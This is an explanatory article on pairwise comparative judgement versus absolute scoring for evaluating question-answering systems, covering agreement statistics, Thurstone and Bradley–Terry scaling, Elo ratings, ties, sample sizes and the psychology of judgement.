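# Comparative human judgement for evaluating question-answering systems

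## What is comparative judgement, and how does it differ from scoring?

In comparative judgement, a person looks at two pieces of work side by side and decides which is better. The alternative is absolute scoring, in which the person looks at one piece of work and gives it a mark on a scale. Teachers use both methods to assess essays, and researchers use both to evaluate question-answering systems. These systems are programs, now mostly built on large language models, that write answers to questions asked in ordinary language. The person who compares or scores is called the judge, and a model that does the same job is called an automated judge.

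The choice between comparative judgement and scoring matters most in long-form question answering, where an answer may be a paragraph or a report and no single wording is correct. It matters little for simpler material. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, consider comparison unhelpful for work that a marker can score objectively, such as a spelling test.

Take the question "Why is summer warmer than winter?" and three answers to it.

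- System A writes one sentence: "Because the Earth's axis leans, so in summer your half of the planet gets more direct sunlight."
- System B writes a paragraph: "Summer comes from the lean of the Earth's axis, about 23.4 degrees. In June the northern hemisphere leans towards the Sun, the days grow long and the Sun climbs high in the sky. The lean also brings that hemisphere closer to the Sun, and the shorter distance supplies most of the extra heat. In December the hemispheres change places, which is why Australians can spend Christmas on the beach."
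- An astronomer writes: "The Earth's axis leans by about 23.4 degrees. The hemisphere that leans towards the Sun gets its light at a steeper angle, which concentrates the heat on less ground, and gets it for more hours a day. Distance is not the reason: the Earth is nearest the Sun in early January, in the northern winter."

System A's answer is short and correct. System B's is fuller and more pleasant to read, but its third sentence is wrong, because the lean changes a hemisphere's distance from the Sun by only a few thousand kilometres in 150 million, far too little to matter.

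### Four designs

With these three texts an evaluator can set a judge four different tasks.

| Design | What the judge reads | What the judge decides | What the evaluator gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute scoring | System B's answer | How good it is, from 1 to 5 | An average mark |
| Answer key | System B's answer and the astronomer's | Whether the two agree | A share of correct answers |
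| Two systems compared | System A's answer and system B's | Which is better | A's win rate against B |
| Expert as opponent | System B's answer and the astronomer's | Which is better | B's win rate against the expert |

An absolute score doesn't depend on other answers, so the evaluator can average it over many questions, compare it with a pass mark, and add another system next year without rejudging the old answers. All of this assumes that a 4 means the same thing to every judge on every day, which nothing on the judge's screen guarantees. The judge also needs to know the subject, since someone who knows no astronomy may well give system B a 5.

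The astronomer's text is a reference answer, meaning one that an expert (or a stronger model) has prepared for judging a system's answer against. It can be used in two ways. The first is as an answer key, where the judge checks only whether the system's answer agrees with it. The judge doesn't need to know any astronomy to do this. System B's answer fails because it gives distance as the cause, which the key rules out. The resulting share of correct answers can be low for every system or high for every system, so it helps an evaluator decide whether to rely on any of them. But system A leaves out the longer days, and somebody has to decide beforehand whether an omission counts as a failure. The key also gives no grounds for crediting B's true remark about Australia, and if the astronomer had made a mistake, a correct answer would fail.

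In a pairwise comparison, the judge compares A with B rather than with a written standard, so the result depends heavily on how the question is worded. "Which is more accurate?" favours A, while "Which explains more?" might favour B. Thurstone's first requirement in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the 1927 paper that gave the method its theory, was to specify what the judge is to compare. The comparisons produce a win rate, the share that a system wins against a stated opponent. This rate depends on how ties are counted. A system with 40 wins, 35 losses and 25 ties has a win rate of 40% if ties count as nothing, 52.5% if each counts as half a win, and 53.3% if the evaluator drops them.

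Under any of these rules, a win rate does not show whether either answer is good. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes in which people compared two models' answers and could pick a winner, declare a tie or mark both as bad. They marked both as bad in 17.0% of votes and declared a tie in 18.7%. In the remaining 64% they picked a winner, but the vote does not record whether that answer was any good. If voters had been required to pick a winner, the "both are bad" votes would also have counted as wins.

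A win may not reflect a real difference between answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges that scored answers on a ten-point scale and also compared them in pairs. The mean gap between the scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge's scores differed significantly between the two sets of answers. Both judges still picked winners when they had to choose, and on questions with nearly equal scores they often reversed their verdict when the comparison was repeated. People may be more consistent than these models, but a person who sees no difference must also pick a winner if ties aren't allowed.

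The last design treats the astronomer's text as an opponent to system B's. The judge reads the same two texts as in the answer-key design but now chooses which one they prefer, which can reverse the result. System B's answer fails when checked against the key because of its third sentence, yet a judge who likes its easy manner may prefer it to the astronomer's drier paragraph. The evaluator would then record that a wrong answer beat an expert's. Blinding, or hiding who or what wrote each answer, prevents the expert's reputation from influencing the judge but doesn't make up for the judge's ignorance of astronomy.

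Comparative judgement can recover some of the information a mark gives about whether work meets a standard. Jones and Davies describe studies that anchor the results by including work of known standard among the pieces being compared. One study used official scripts from the boundary between two grades, which tied the scores to national standards in New Zealand. An evaluator of question-answering systems could do the same with answers that experts had already judged barely acceptable. A system that regularly beats those answers has met a minimum standard.

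### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated judgements, by the same judge or by different ones, give the same result. Validity is how far a judgement measures what it is meant to measure, such as correctness. Judgements can easily be reliable without being valid. Suppose ten judges all believe, as many people do, that summer is warm because the Sun is closer. System B gives that explanation and system A gives the correct one, so all ten judges agree, wrongly, that B's answer is more accurate.

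*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey by Artstein and Poesio, argues that reliability comes first, because if judges are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the material. But judges who agree may still share a prejudice and all be mistaken. Shared error is more dangerous for evaluation than random disagreement, which tends to average out over several hundred questions. A shared mistake stays in the average however many judges the evaluator hires.

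Evidence of validity therefore has to come from outside the judgements. Jones and Davies describe a case from school mathematics, where researchers worried that comparing written explanations might reward good prose. Students' mathematics grades predicted the results of the comparison but their English grades did not, which suggests that the judges were responding to the mathematics. For a question-answering system, a similar check would be whether the winning answers are also correct according to an answer key. Without such a check, it is hard to find out afterwards what a comparison measured, because the judge records only a choice and leaves no marked-up script. Some platforms make this easier by letting judges add a comment to each verdict.

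### How to measure agreement

Reliability is easier to put a number on. The obvious number is raw agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Suppose two judges compare answers to 100 questions, with no ties allowed, and choose the same answer 70 times. Two people tossing coins would have matched about 50 times. An agreement statistic corrects for this, and the best known is Cohen's kappa:

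$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two judges have a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, so they achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

Raw agreement cannot be compared across formats, because the level of agreement expected by chance depends on the number of options. Suppose the same judges score 100 answers from 1 to 5 and give the same mark 40 times. Random marks spread evenly over the scale would match 20 times in 100, so kappa is (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25. Comparison, with 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.40, is still ahead, but by much less than the raw percentages suggest, and 52% agreement on the five-point scale would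 give the same kappa. If the comparison also allows ties and the three outcomes are equally likely, chance agreement falls to a third, and 70% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.55.

Kappa is not an entirely fair way to compare formats either. Plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, which lowers the measured agreement between judges whose scores usually differ by only one mark. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, works with any number of judges and with missing judgements, and can count a small difference as less disagreement than a large one. But the evaluator has to choose how much less, and the result depends on that choice.

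The 50% chance agreement in the first example was also a simplification. Cohen's version calculates chance agreement from how often each judge used each category. Artstein and Poesio give an example with the same 70% agreement, in which one judge used the first category 30 times in 100 and the other 40 times. Chance agreement is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa drops from 0.4 to 0.348.

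That correction for chance is small, but it becomes very large when nearly every item falls into one category. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether an assistant applies a user's remembered preference only where it fits. Two annotators checked 200 of its items, each a pair of situations rather than a pair of rival answers. One annotator accepted all 200 as properly matched and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the items, but kappa was 0. Someone who accepts every item and someone who accepts 99.5% of them would agree 99.5% of the time by chance, so the annotators' agreement was no better than chance. The same two people also judged whether the preference applied in each of 400 situations, where both answers were common. Their raw agreement was slightly lower, at 99.25%, but kappa was 0.985. On a third question, both answered yes all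 400 times, which left kappa undefined (zero divided by zero).

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports the same pattern in another dataset. Two domain experts agreed on 92.1% of 542 items but had a kappa of −0.014, because almost all the labels were "correct". A variant of kappa that adjusts for this imbalance gave 0.841 for the same judgements.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa. They treat reliability as the ability to tell categories apart, and when one category is rare, kappa mostly measures whether the judges agree about that category. In PairPref, one annotator made the only rejection, and the other disagreed. I would add that a kappa of zero in such a case doesn't mean the annotators were careless, because there were too few rejections to learn anything from.

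When judges compare answers, kappa can depend on how the evaluator labels their verdicts. Suppose system A is so much stronger than system B that each of two judges independently prefers it 95% of the time. They will agree on 90.5% of questions. If the evaluator records verdicts as "A" or "B", chance agreement is also 90.5% and kappa is 0. If the screen shows A on the left for half of the questions and the evaluator records the same verdicts as "left" or "right", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.81. A reader therefore needs the raw agreement, the labels and the count in each category to interpret kappa.

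There is also no settled threshold for acceptable agreement between judges. Computational linguists have tended to ask for 0.8 and to allow tentative conclusions from 0.67, while many medical researchers accept much lower values. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of threshold "little more than a black art". They are firmer that judges should work independently, because if judges discuss their verdicts before recording them, the figure no longer measures whether other people could reproduce the result.

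### From handwriting to language models

Psychologists were comparing things in pairs as early as the nineteenth century, according to the *Editorial* (2022) in Research Matters, a Cambridge assessment journal. In the 1920s, Thurstone developed a model for turning such judgements into positions on a scale, and he already had handwriting, children's drawings and English composition in mind as well as weights and shades of grey. British exam boards began using the method in 1996 to check whether their standards matched, and in 2004 the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt proposed it as a replacement for marking. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97. Their software chose each pair based on earlier judgements, which Jones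 and Davies warn can inflate the figure. Meanwhile, machine translation researchers had begun asking judges to rank translations as well as score them. With language models, the method reached the general public through the website Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million of these votes. The site turns the votes into one score per model using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that relates the odds of one model beating another to the difference in their scores.

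## How do verdicts of "A is better than B" become scores?

A single verdict that system A's answer is better than system B's shows which answer is better but not by how much. The gap between the systems can be estimated from how often A wins over many comparisons. If A wins 51% of them, the two systems are nearly equal, and if A wins 95%, they are far apart. Thurstone's 1927 paper gives a method for calculating the size of the gap from the percentage.

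### Thurstone's model

Thurstone started from the fact that people contradict themselves. A judge who prefers one handwriting sample today may prefer the other next week, so a piece of work cannot make the same impression every time. System B's paragraph about summer may seem thorough on one reading and long-winded on the next, and its impressions spread out around an average. In each comparison, the judge picks whichever answer makes the better impression at that moment. If the two averages are close, the weaker answer will often win. If they are far apart, it almost never will. The share of wins therefore reveals the distance between the averages, measured against the spread:

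$$S_A - S_B = x_{AB}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the averages, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the spreads (as standard deviations), and $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions in the same comparison. $x_{AB}$ is A's share of wins converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.67 for 75% and 1.64 for 95%.

Nobody can solve this equation as it stands, because each new pair of answers supplies one share of wins and may bring one more unknown correlation. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that all answers have the same spread and that $r$ is zero. With that spread as the unit, the formula becomes

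$$S_A - S_B = 1.4142\,x_{AB}$$

where 1.4142 is the square root of 2. A system that wins 75% of the time is 0.95 units ahead. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", and its assumptions can fail in ways that matter for question answering.

The assumption of equal spread fails when one answer divides opinion and another strikes everyone as adequate. Zero correlation is also doubtful, since a judge in a generous mood will think better of both answers. Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, showed that this is harmless if the mood adds the same amount to both impressions, because that amount cancels when one is subtracted from the other. When verdicts come from many judges, the model also assumes that their impressions form a single normal curve. Thurstone thought this safe unless the group was "split in some curious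 way with prejudices" about particular features. Judges of long answers may well be split like that, with some wanting brevity and others detail.

### The Bradley–Terry model and Elo ratings

Most evaluators of language models use the Bradley–Terry model instead. It gives each system one score, here $a$ and $b$, and sets the probability that A wins at

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

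The gap $a - b$ is then the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning, or its log-odds. This is Case V with a logistic curve in place of the normal one, and Andrich notes that after rescaling the two curves always differ by less than 0.01. *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) adds that Bradley–Terry gives slightly smaller gaps than Case V when the win rate is near 50% and slightly larger ones when it is near 0% or 100%.

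Suppose A beats B in 15 of 20 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, and the gap between their scores is the natural log of the odds, 1.10. B beats a third system, C, in 12 of 20, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1 and a gap of 0.41. Adding the gaps is equivalent to multiplying the odds, so the odds that A beats C should be 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%, although nobody has compared the two. Thurstone's Case V also predicts 82%.

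Published scores are often on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the usual conversion, which multiplies the Bradley–Terry score by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adds 1,500.

| Win rate | Odds | Bradley–Terry gap | Elo gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 | 70 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 82% | 4.5 to 1 | 1.50 | 261 |
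| 91% | 10 to 1 | 2.30 | 400 |

"Elo" is also the name of a method for updating ratings after every game. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more when the result is a surprise. The final ratings depend on the order of the games. For example, if two systems start at 1,500 and play two games, winning one each, with at most 32 points at stake per game, the system that won first ends on 1,498.5 and the other on 1,501.5. Counting the order makes some sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't change. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform for comparing systems on questions about the scientific literature, therefore fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the verdicts at once and reports the results as Elo ratings.

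### When the verdicts go round in a circle

Now suppose the evaluator does compare A with C, and A wins only 9 of 20. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This breaks transitivity, the property that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The software will still produce three scores, but no set of three scores can reproduce this cycle.

| Comparison | Observed win rate | Win rate from the fitted scores |
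| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 75% | 62% |
| B against C | 60% | 47% |
| C against A | 55% | 42% |

The fitted scores are off by 13 percentage points for every pair. They rank the systems A, C, B, even though B beat C. A reader cannot tell this from the ranking alone.

Verdicts can form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, when quality has more than one dimension. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a sensible rule that leads to this, using job applicants who differ in intelligence and experience. To apply the rule to answers, suppose A, B and C deserve 2, 3 and 4 for accuracy and 6, 4 and 2 for clarity. A judge cares most about accuracy but doesn't trust a difference of one point, and in that case decides on clarity. A then beats B and B beats C on clarity, but C beats A on accuracy because they differ by two points.

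Tversky tested the idea with five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. He showed the chances as coloured sectors on discs, which made small differences hard to see. After a preliminary session with 18 Harvard students, he kept the eight whose choices suggested intransitive preferences, and each of them chose between every pair 20 times over five weeks. Most took the bigger prize when the gambles were neighbours in the series and the better chance when they were far apart. Six of the eight were intransitive, five of them to a statistically significant degree. Afterwards, the students were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive. Because Tversky had selected both the gambles and the people, the experiment shows that stable circles of preference can occur, but not that they are common.

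*Transitivity of preferences*, a later reanalysis of Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, disputes even that conclusion. It argues that much of the evidence fits people whose preferences are transitive at any one time but change between choices. Similarly, a group of judges can produce a circle even if each judge is consistent. If a third of them rank the systems A, B, C from best to worst, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. In either case, the evaluator can ask about accuracy and clarity separately and report two scores.

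The evaluator should first check whether the circle arose by chance. With only 20 comparisons per pair, the predicted 82% has a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 95%, and a discrepancy this large would occur by chance about one time in 25. The evaluator should therefore collect more verdicts before deciding whether to abandon the single scale. With many systems, some circles are almost certain to appear by chance. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) estimates how many to expect by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to Chatbot Arena votes and using the fitted scores to generate 2,000 artificial sets of votes. Any circular pattern in those sets is due to chance, so the real votes must show a stronger one to count as evidence against a single scale.

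A single score can also fail even when the verdicts don't run in a circle. Bakshi and colleagues found that Arena votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry scores predicted, compared with 1.12 times for different models from the same company. They attribute this to near-copies differing in only a few details, which voters then use to decide. In Thurstone's terms, the two impressions are correlated, but Case V assumes they are not. Developers care most about how a new version compares with the old one, which is where this error occurs, so the direct votes between the two are a better guide than the gap in their scores.

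### Connections and the missing zero

Bradley–Terry scores can rank two systems that were never compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons links them. If judges compare A only with B, and C only with D, the verdicts give no information about how A and B compare with C and D. The evaluator could add 5 to the scores of both C and D without changing the predictions for either pair. A simple safeguard is to list the systems, compare each with the next and the last with the first, and then add random pairs.

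Finite scores also require wins in both directions. If A wins all 20 of its comparisons with B, the estimated odds are infinite, and so is the gap between their scores. Tsukida and Gupta mention the common fix of recording 19.5 wins and half a loss. This gives a gap of 3.66, but that number depends heavily on the choice of a half. They prefer to fit all the systems together, which helps if A has lost to another system. If A has never lost, its score has no upper limit until the evaluator adds an assumption, such as a penalty on extreme scores.

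Even a well-connected scale has no natural zero. Tsukida and Gupta compare it to a thermometer, where the difference between two readings is meaningful but the position of zero is a convention. Some evaluators set the average score to zero, and the Elo conversion sets it to 1,500. Either way, a score depends on which other systems took part. A system can lose 50 points when stronger ones join and raise the average, so a score of 1,600 may not mean the same thing on two different leaderboards.

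A fixed opponent gives scores the same meaning whatever other systems are in the pool. If the evaluator gives the astronomer's answers a score of zero and keeps them unchanged from year to year, a system's score is its log-odds of beating the astronomer. A score of 0.41 then means a predicted win rate of 60% against the astronomer. The choice of opponent matters, and the opponent has to stay the same, because a different one (particularly another model) can change the order of the systems.

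### What to do with ties

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties. Chatbot Arena counts each tie as half a win and half a loss, and most evaluators have copied this. The rule for ties affects the scores just as it affects a win rate. Suppose A wins 15 comparisons, loses 5 and ties 20. A leads by 191 Elo points if the evaluator drops the ties, but by only 89 if they count as half-wins. If ties stay in the total but give A no credit, A looks like the weaker system, even though it won three times as often as it lost.

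Statisticians have extended the model to include ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two extensions, one by Rao and Kupper and one by Davidson, in which ties become more likely as the scores get closer. Arena votes do not bear this out. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three sets of votes in which 30% to 40% were ties. In the largest set, with 106,000 votes, closely matched models tied hardly more often than badly matched ones. Ties depended more on the question, and were about 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, as rated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When Tang and colleagues stopped ties from changing the ratings, the ratings predicted later votes slightly better, by a relative 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system.

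If most ties come from easy questions, counting them as half-wins draws the scores together for reasons that have little to do with the systems. That is a reason to leave ties out of a ranking. But if a win rate is meant to show a buyer how often a better system would make a noticeable difference, ties should stay in. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reduced ties in advance by selecting the prompts on which two models' responses differed most, with up to 54% fewer ties among the top fifth. This saves judges' time, but a win rate from those prompts will exaggerate how often ordinary users would see a difference.

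### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose system A beats system B in 110 of 200 independent comparisons, a win rate of 55%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 / 200}$, or 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 62%. On the Elo scale, A leads by 35 points, but the interval runs from 13 points behind to 84 ahead, so the evaluator can't yet rule out that B is better. At the same win rate, it would take about 400 comparisons for the interval to exclude 50%, and 800 to halve its original width. Leaderboards need the same caution, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that Chatbot Arena uses these intervals as well as the scores to rank models.

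This interval assumes that the 200 verdicts are independent. Suppose instead that they came from five judges who each compared the same 40 pairs of answers. If A happened to do well on a question, all five judges will tend to favour it, so the fifth verdict adds little to the first four. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the equivalent number of independent verdicts by dividing the actual number by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of verdicts per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With five verdicts per question and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 verdicts are equivalent to about 67 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 43% and 67%. If the judges agreed perfectly, the 200 would be equivalent to 40. An evaluator who wants to find out which system is better therefore usually gains more from adding questions than from adding judges, although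 more judges do help settle which of two particular answers is better.

Researchers in education have a different rule, which concerns whole sets of items such as essays. They use a statistic called scale separation reliability (SSR), the share of the variance in the scores that is not measurement error:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

$SD^2$ is the variance of the estimated scores and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. If $SD^2$ is 2.0 and $MSE$ is 0.4, the SSR is 0.8.

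Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, recommend at least 41 comparisons per item. They simulated comparisons between items whose true scores they knew, so they could check the scale separation reliability (SSR) against the real reliability. The figure of 41 is for their most demanding case, 20 items that differ little in quality, and their loosest margin, which allows the SSR to fall up to 0.10 below the real reliability. A margin of 0.05 takes 72 comparisons per item, and 0.03 takes 112. The scores may be reliable with fewer comparisons, but the SSR would not be a safe way to check.

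Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, suggest a less strict rule, based on reanalysing the raw verdicts from 101 sets of real comparisons. They recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are items. Each comparison involves two items, so each item appears in about 20. For 20 essays, that means 200 comparisons, against 410 under the stricter rule. They also suggest aiming for an SSR of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. Their data also show that SSR is inflated when software chooses the pairs, as with the geography essays. The average SSR in those studies was 0.92, compared with 0.85 in other studies with similar numbers of comparisons.

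Extra comparisons do not always help. Three sets in the reanalysis had more than 100 comparisons per item and still fell short of 0.8. In all three, members of the public had compared foods (iced coffee, ice cream and pizza), and people's tastes differ.

Neither rule transfers easily to question-answering systems. The SSR falls when the items are close together, and leading systems may be only a few dozen Elo points apart, whereas essays from one school year vary widely. For ten systems whose true scores have a standard deviation of 35 Elo points, reaching an SSR of 0.8 would take 300 to 400 comparisons per system, even if all the comparisons were independent. The educational figures are a better guide when the items are individual answers of very mixed quality.

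### Rankings from wins and rankings from marks

A verdict of "A is better than B" counts the same whether A is slightly better or much better. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) examines the effect of this by ranking the same systems both with ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy, and with a Bradley–Terry model. A formula, rather than a person, decided each comparison in favour of the output closer to the correct one, so the results concern the arithmetic of scoring and not human judgement.

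Levtsov and Ustalov conclude that the ordinary measures, which they call global scores, give more reliable overall rankings. In one test, they ranked nine programs that estimate the probability that a comment is toxic. The least accurate program came first in the Bradley–Terry ranking because it answered only 0 or 1. Whenever it was right, it was closer to the truth than a program that answered 0.9, and when it was badly wrong, it lost only one comparison. After they rounded every program's answers to 0 or 1, it dropped to last place. Rounding also turned 88% of the comparisons into ties, and they warn that rankings need many more comparisons when ties are frequent. Pairwise ranking was also poor at separating nearly identical systems.

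Some researchers see an advantage in pairwise ranking where quality is hard to define, as it is for long answers, and where a good system makes rare but serious mistakes. When they added long strings of random text to 5% of the outputs of several text generators, the damaged systems fell towards the bottom under two of the three global measures, while the pairwise ranking stayed largely stable. This stability is useful if the rare failures are glitches that a developer can fix. But a medical question-answering system that gives excellent answers 95% of the time and dangerous ones the other 5% could still win nearly all its comparisons, so its evaluators would have to count the dangerous answers separately.

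## Why might people compare answers more reliably than they score them?

A verdict on which answer is better doesn't record how much better it is, so comparison has to make up for that loss by being more reliable or quicker than scoring. There are statistical and psychological reasons to expect it to be more reliable, based on how generously different judges mark and what kinds of judgement people make well.

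### Harsh and lenient judges

Suppose two judges score the same two answers out of ten.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First judge | 8 | 7 |
| Second judge | 5 | 4 |

Both judges think A is better by one mark. But if the first judge scores only B and the second scores only A, B comes out ahead by 7 to 5, because the second judge is three marks more severe. In a simple model, a score is the quality of the answer, minus the judge's severity, plus noise:

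$$x = q - s + e$$

The noise $e$ covers whatever affects one judge's reading of one answer, such as a lapse of attention. When the same judge scores both answers, the difference between the scores is

$$x_A - x_B = (q_A - s + e_A) - (q_B - s + e_B) = (q_A - q_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

A judge's severity doesn't affect a comparison. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) explain in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* that judges need only put the work in the same order. The difficulty of the question doesn't affect a comparison either, because both answers in a pair are always to the same question. When judges score answers separately, they may give lower marks to every answer to a hard question, which penalises a system that happened to get more hard questions.

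Differences in judges' severity can have a large effect. Suppose A is one mark better than B, severity varies between judges with a standard deviation of one mark, and the noise has a standard deviation of half a mark. If different judges score the two answers, the better answer gets the higher score about 74% of the time. If one judge scores both, this rises to 92%. Averaging over many questions helps if the evaluator assigns judges at random, but it can take up to five times as many questions to match the precision of having one judge score both answers. If one judge scores all of A's answers and another scores all of B's, extra questions don't reduce the error caused by their difference in severity.

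However, the 92% comes from having one judge score both answers and subtracting one score from the other, which doesn't require asking for a comparison. Severity is therefore a reason to give both answers to the same judge, but not in itself a reason to ask for a verdict on which is better instead of two scores. A verdict does have some smaller advantages. It is unaffected if one judge spreads scores more widely than another, or grows harsher during the week. It can also separate two answers that would both have received 4 out of 5.

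Comparison does not remove the noise specific to each answer. A judge who overlooks the false sentence in system B's paragraph about summer will overrate that paragraph whether scoring it alone or comparing it with another. The difference between two scores also contains the errors in both, so if those errors are independent and equally large, the difference is √2 (about 1.41) times as noisy as a single score.

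Comparative marking in schools owes some of its reliability simply to extra reading. Kelly and colleagues cite an overview of 16 exercises in which the scale separation reliability ran from 0.73 to 0.99, higher than essay marking usually achieves. But judges in those exercises read each script many times, whereas a conventionally marked script is usually read once or twice. Averaging more readings makes any method more reliable, so a fair test has to give both methods the same amount of reading.

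### Is all judgement comparison?

The psychological argument starts from a puzzle that George Miller described in 1956. People can easily tell two tones apart, but they are surprisingly bad at identifying tones one at a time when the tones differ only in loudness or pitch. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews half a century of experiments on this. In a typical experiment, each tone has a number, and the participant hears one tone and tries to name its number.

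Researchers measure performance in bits. Identifying two equally likely tones without error is worth one bit, four tones two bits, and eight tones three bits. For loudness, people reach a limit of about 2.2 bits, equivalent to identifying fewer than five levels perfectly. For saltiness, the limit is about 1.7 bits, or three levels. The highest figure that Stewart and colleagues list is 4.5 bits, for the angle of a line. Spacing the tones further apart barely helps. In one experiment, widening the range from 420–563 hertz to 363–652 hertz had almost no effect on accuracy.

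These limits suggest that a judge cannot use a hundred-point scale consistently, but they do not show that a comparison is more informative than a score. A judge who used five levels perfectly would provide up to 2.3 bits per score and at most one bit per comparison. Comparison has the advantage when two answers fall within the same level, because scores cannot separate them, while a judge who sees both together might. The figure of about five levels comes from tones that differed in only one way, so it is uncertain how far it applies to answers, which differ in many.

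Another psychologist, Donald Laming, went further than Miller and claimed that "there is no absolute judgment". In his view, a judge who gives an answer 4 out of 5 has compared it with something, perhaps the previous answer or a good one from last week. Two judges can then disagree because they compared the answer with different things. Pairwise comparison removes that source of disagreement by giving every judge the same two answers to compare.

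Stewart and colleagues built a similar idea into the relative judgement model, a mathematical model of the tone experiments. In this model, the listener has no lasting memory of how loud each tone is. The listener estimates how far the new tone is from the previous one and adds that distance to the previous tone's number, which the experimenter has just revealed. If the last tone was number 4 and the new one sounds two steps louder, the listener says 6. Traces of earlier differences distort the estimate, which would explain the well-documented bias of responses towards the previous tone and away from the ones before it.

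If people mark answers in this way, each mark depends partly on what the judge read just before. The parallel is imperfect because judges are not told the correct mark after each answer. But the same pull towards the previous item appears when people choose their own numbers for loudness, which is closer to marking. It also appears in tasks that ask about relative intensity, so it may affect comparisons too.

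The model is in dispute. Critics found that it wrongly predicts poor accuracy when a very soft tone follows a very loud one, and Stewart (2007) defended it in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*. In *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, Guest, Adelman and Kent tested the model's central assumption with eight lines of different lengths. They asked people to report how many steps longer or shorter each line was than the one before, which, according to the model, people always do. People did this poorly, and their errors followed a different pattern from those they made when they simply identified the lines. Guest and colleagues think it more likely that people match each line against remembered examples, though they call the matter contentious.

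Stating how much a line differs in length from one no longer on the screen is a different task from choosing the longer of two visible lines, so their result does not count against pairwise comparison. Another of their experiments offers some support for pairwise comparison. Students matched a line more accurately when all eight lengths were on the screen than when they identified lines from memory, although they still made many mistakes. Seeing the lines together seems to help, whichever theory is right.

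### Does the psychology apply to long answers?

Kelly and colleagues doubt that this psychology justifies comparative marking. Advocates often say that people are better at comparing than at scoring, but they rarely cite anything beyond Thurstone and Laming, and they usually quote only half of Laming's claim. The other half is that people's comparisons are "little better than ordinal", meaning that they put things in order but give little information about how far apart those things are.

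That remark is not a serious problem for pairwise comparison, which only requires people to put answers in order. Laming's other conclusions are a bigger problem, because they imply that people are better at comparing than at scoring but not good at either. Laming argued that people with no objective basis for a comparison cannot resist irrelevant suggestions, and that examinations should stick to questions that markers can mark objectively.

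Kelly and colleagues also object that Thurstone worked with material that people can take in almost at once, such as handwriting samples and short statements, and was sceptical about using the method on very mixed material. A judge can look at two handwriting samples together but has to read two long answers one after the other. By the end of the second, the judge may be comparing it with a memory of the first, or judging it against a private standard of what a good answer looks like, which comparison is supposed to make unnecessary. The problem probably gets worse as answers get longer, so evidence from one-paragraph answers may not apply to ten-page reports.

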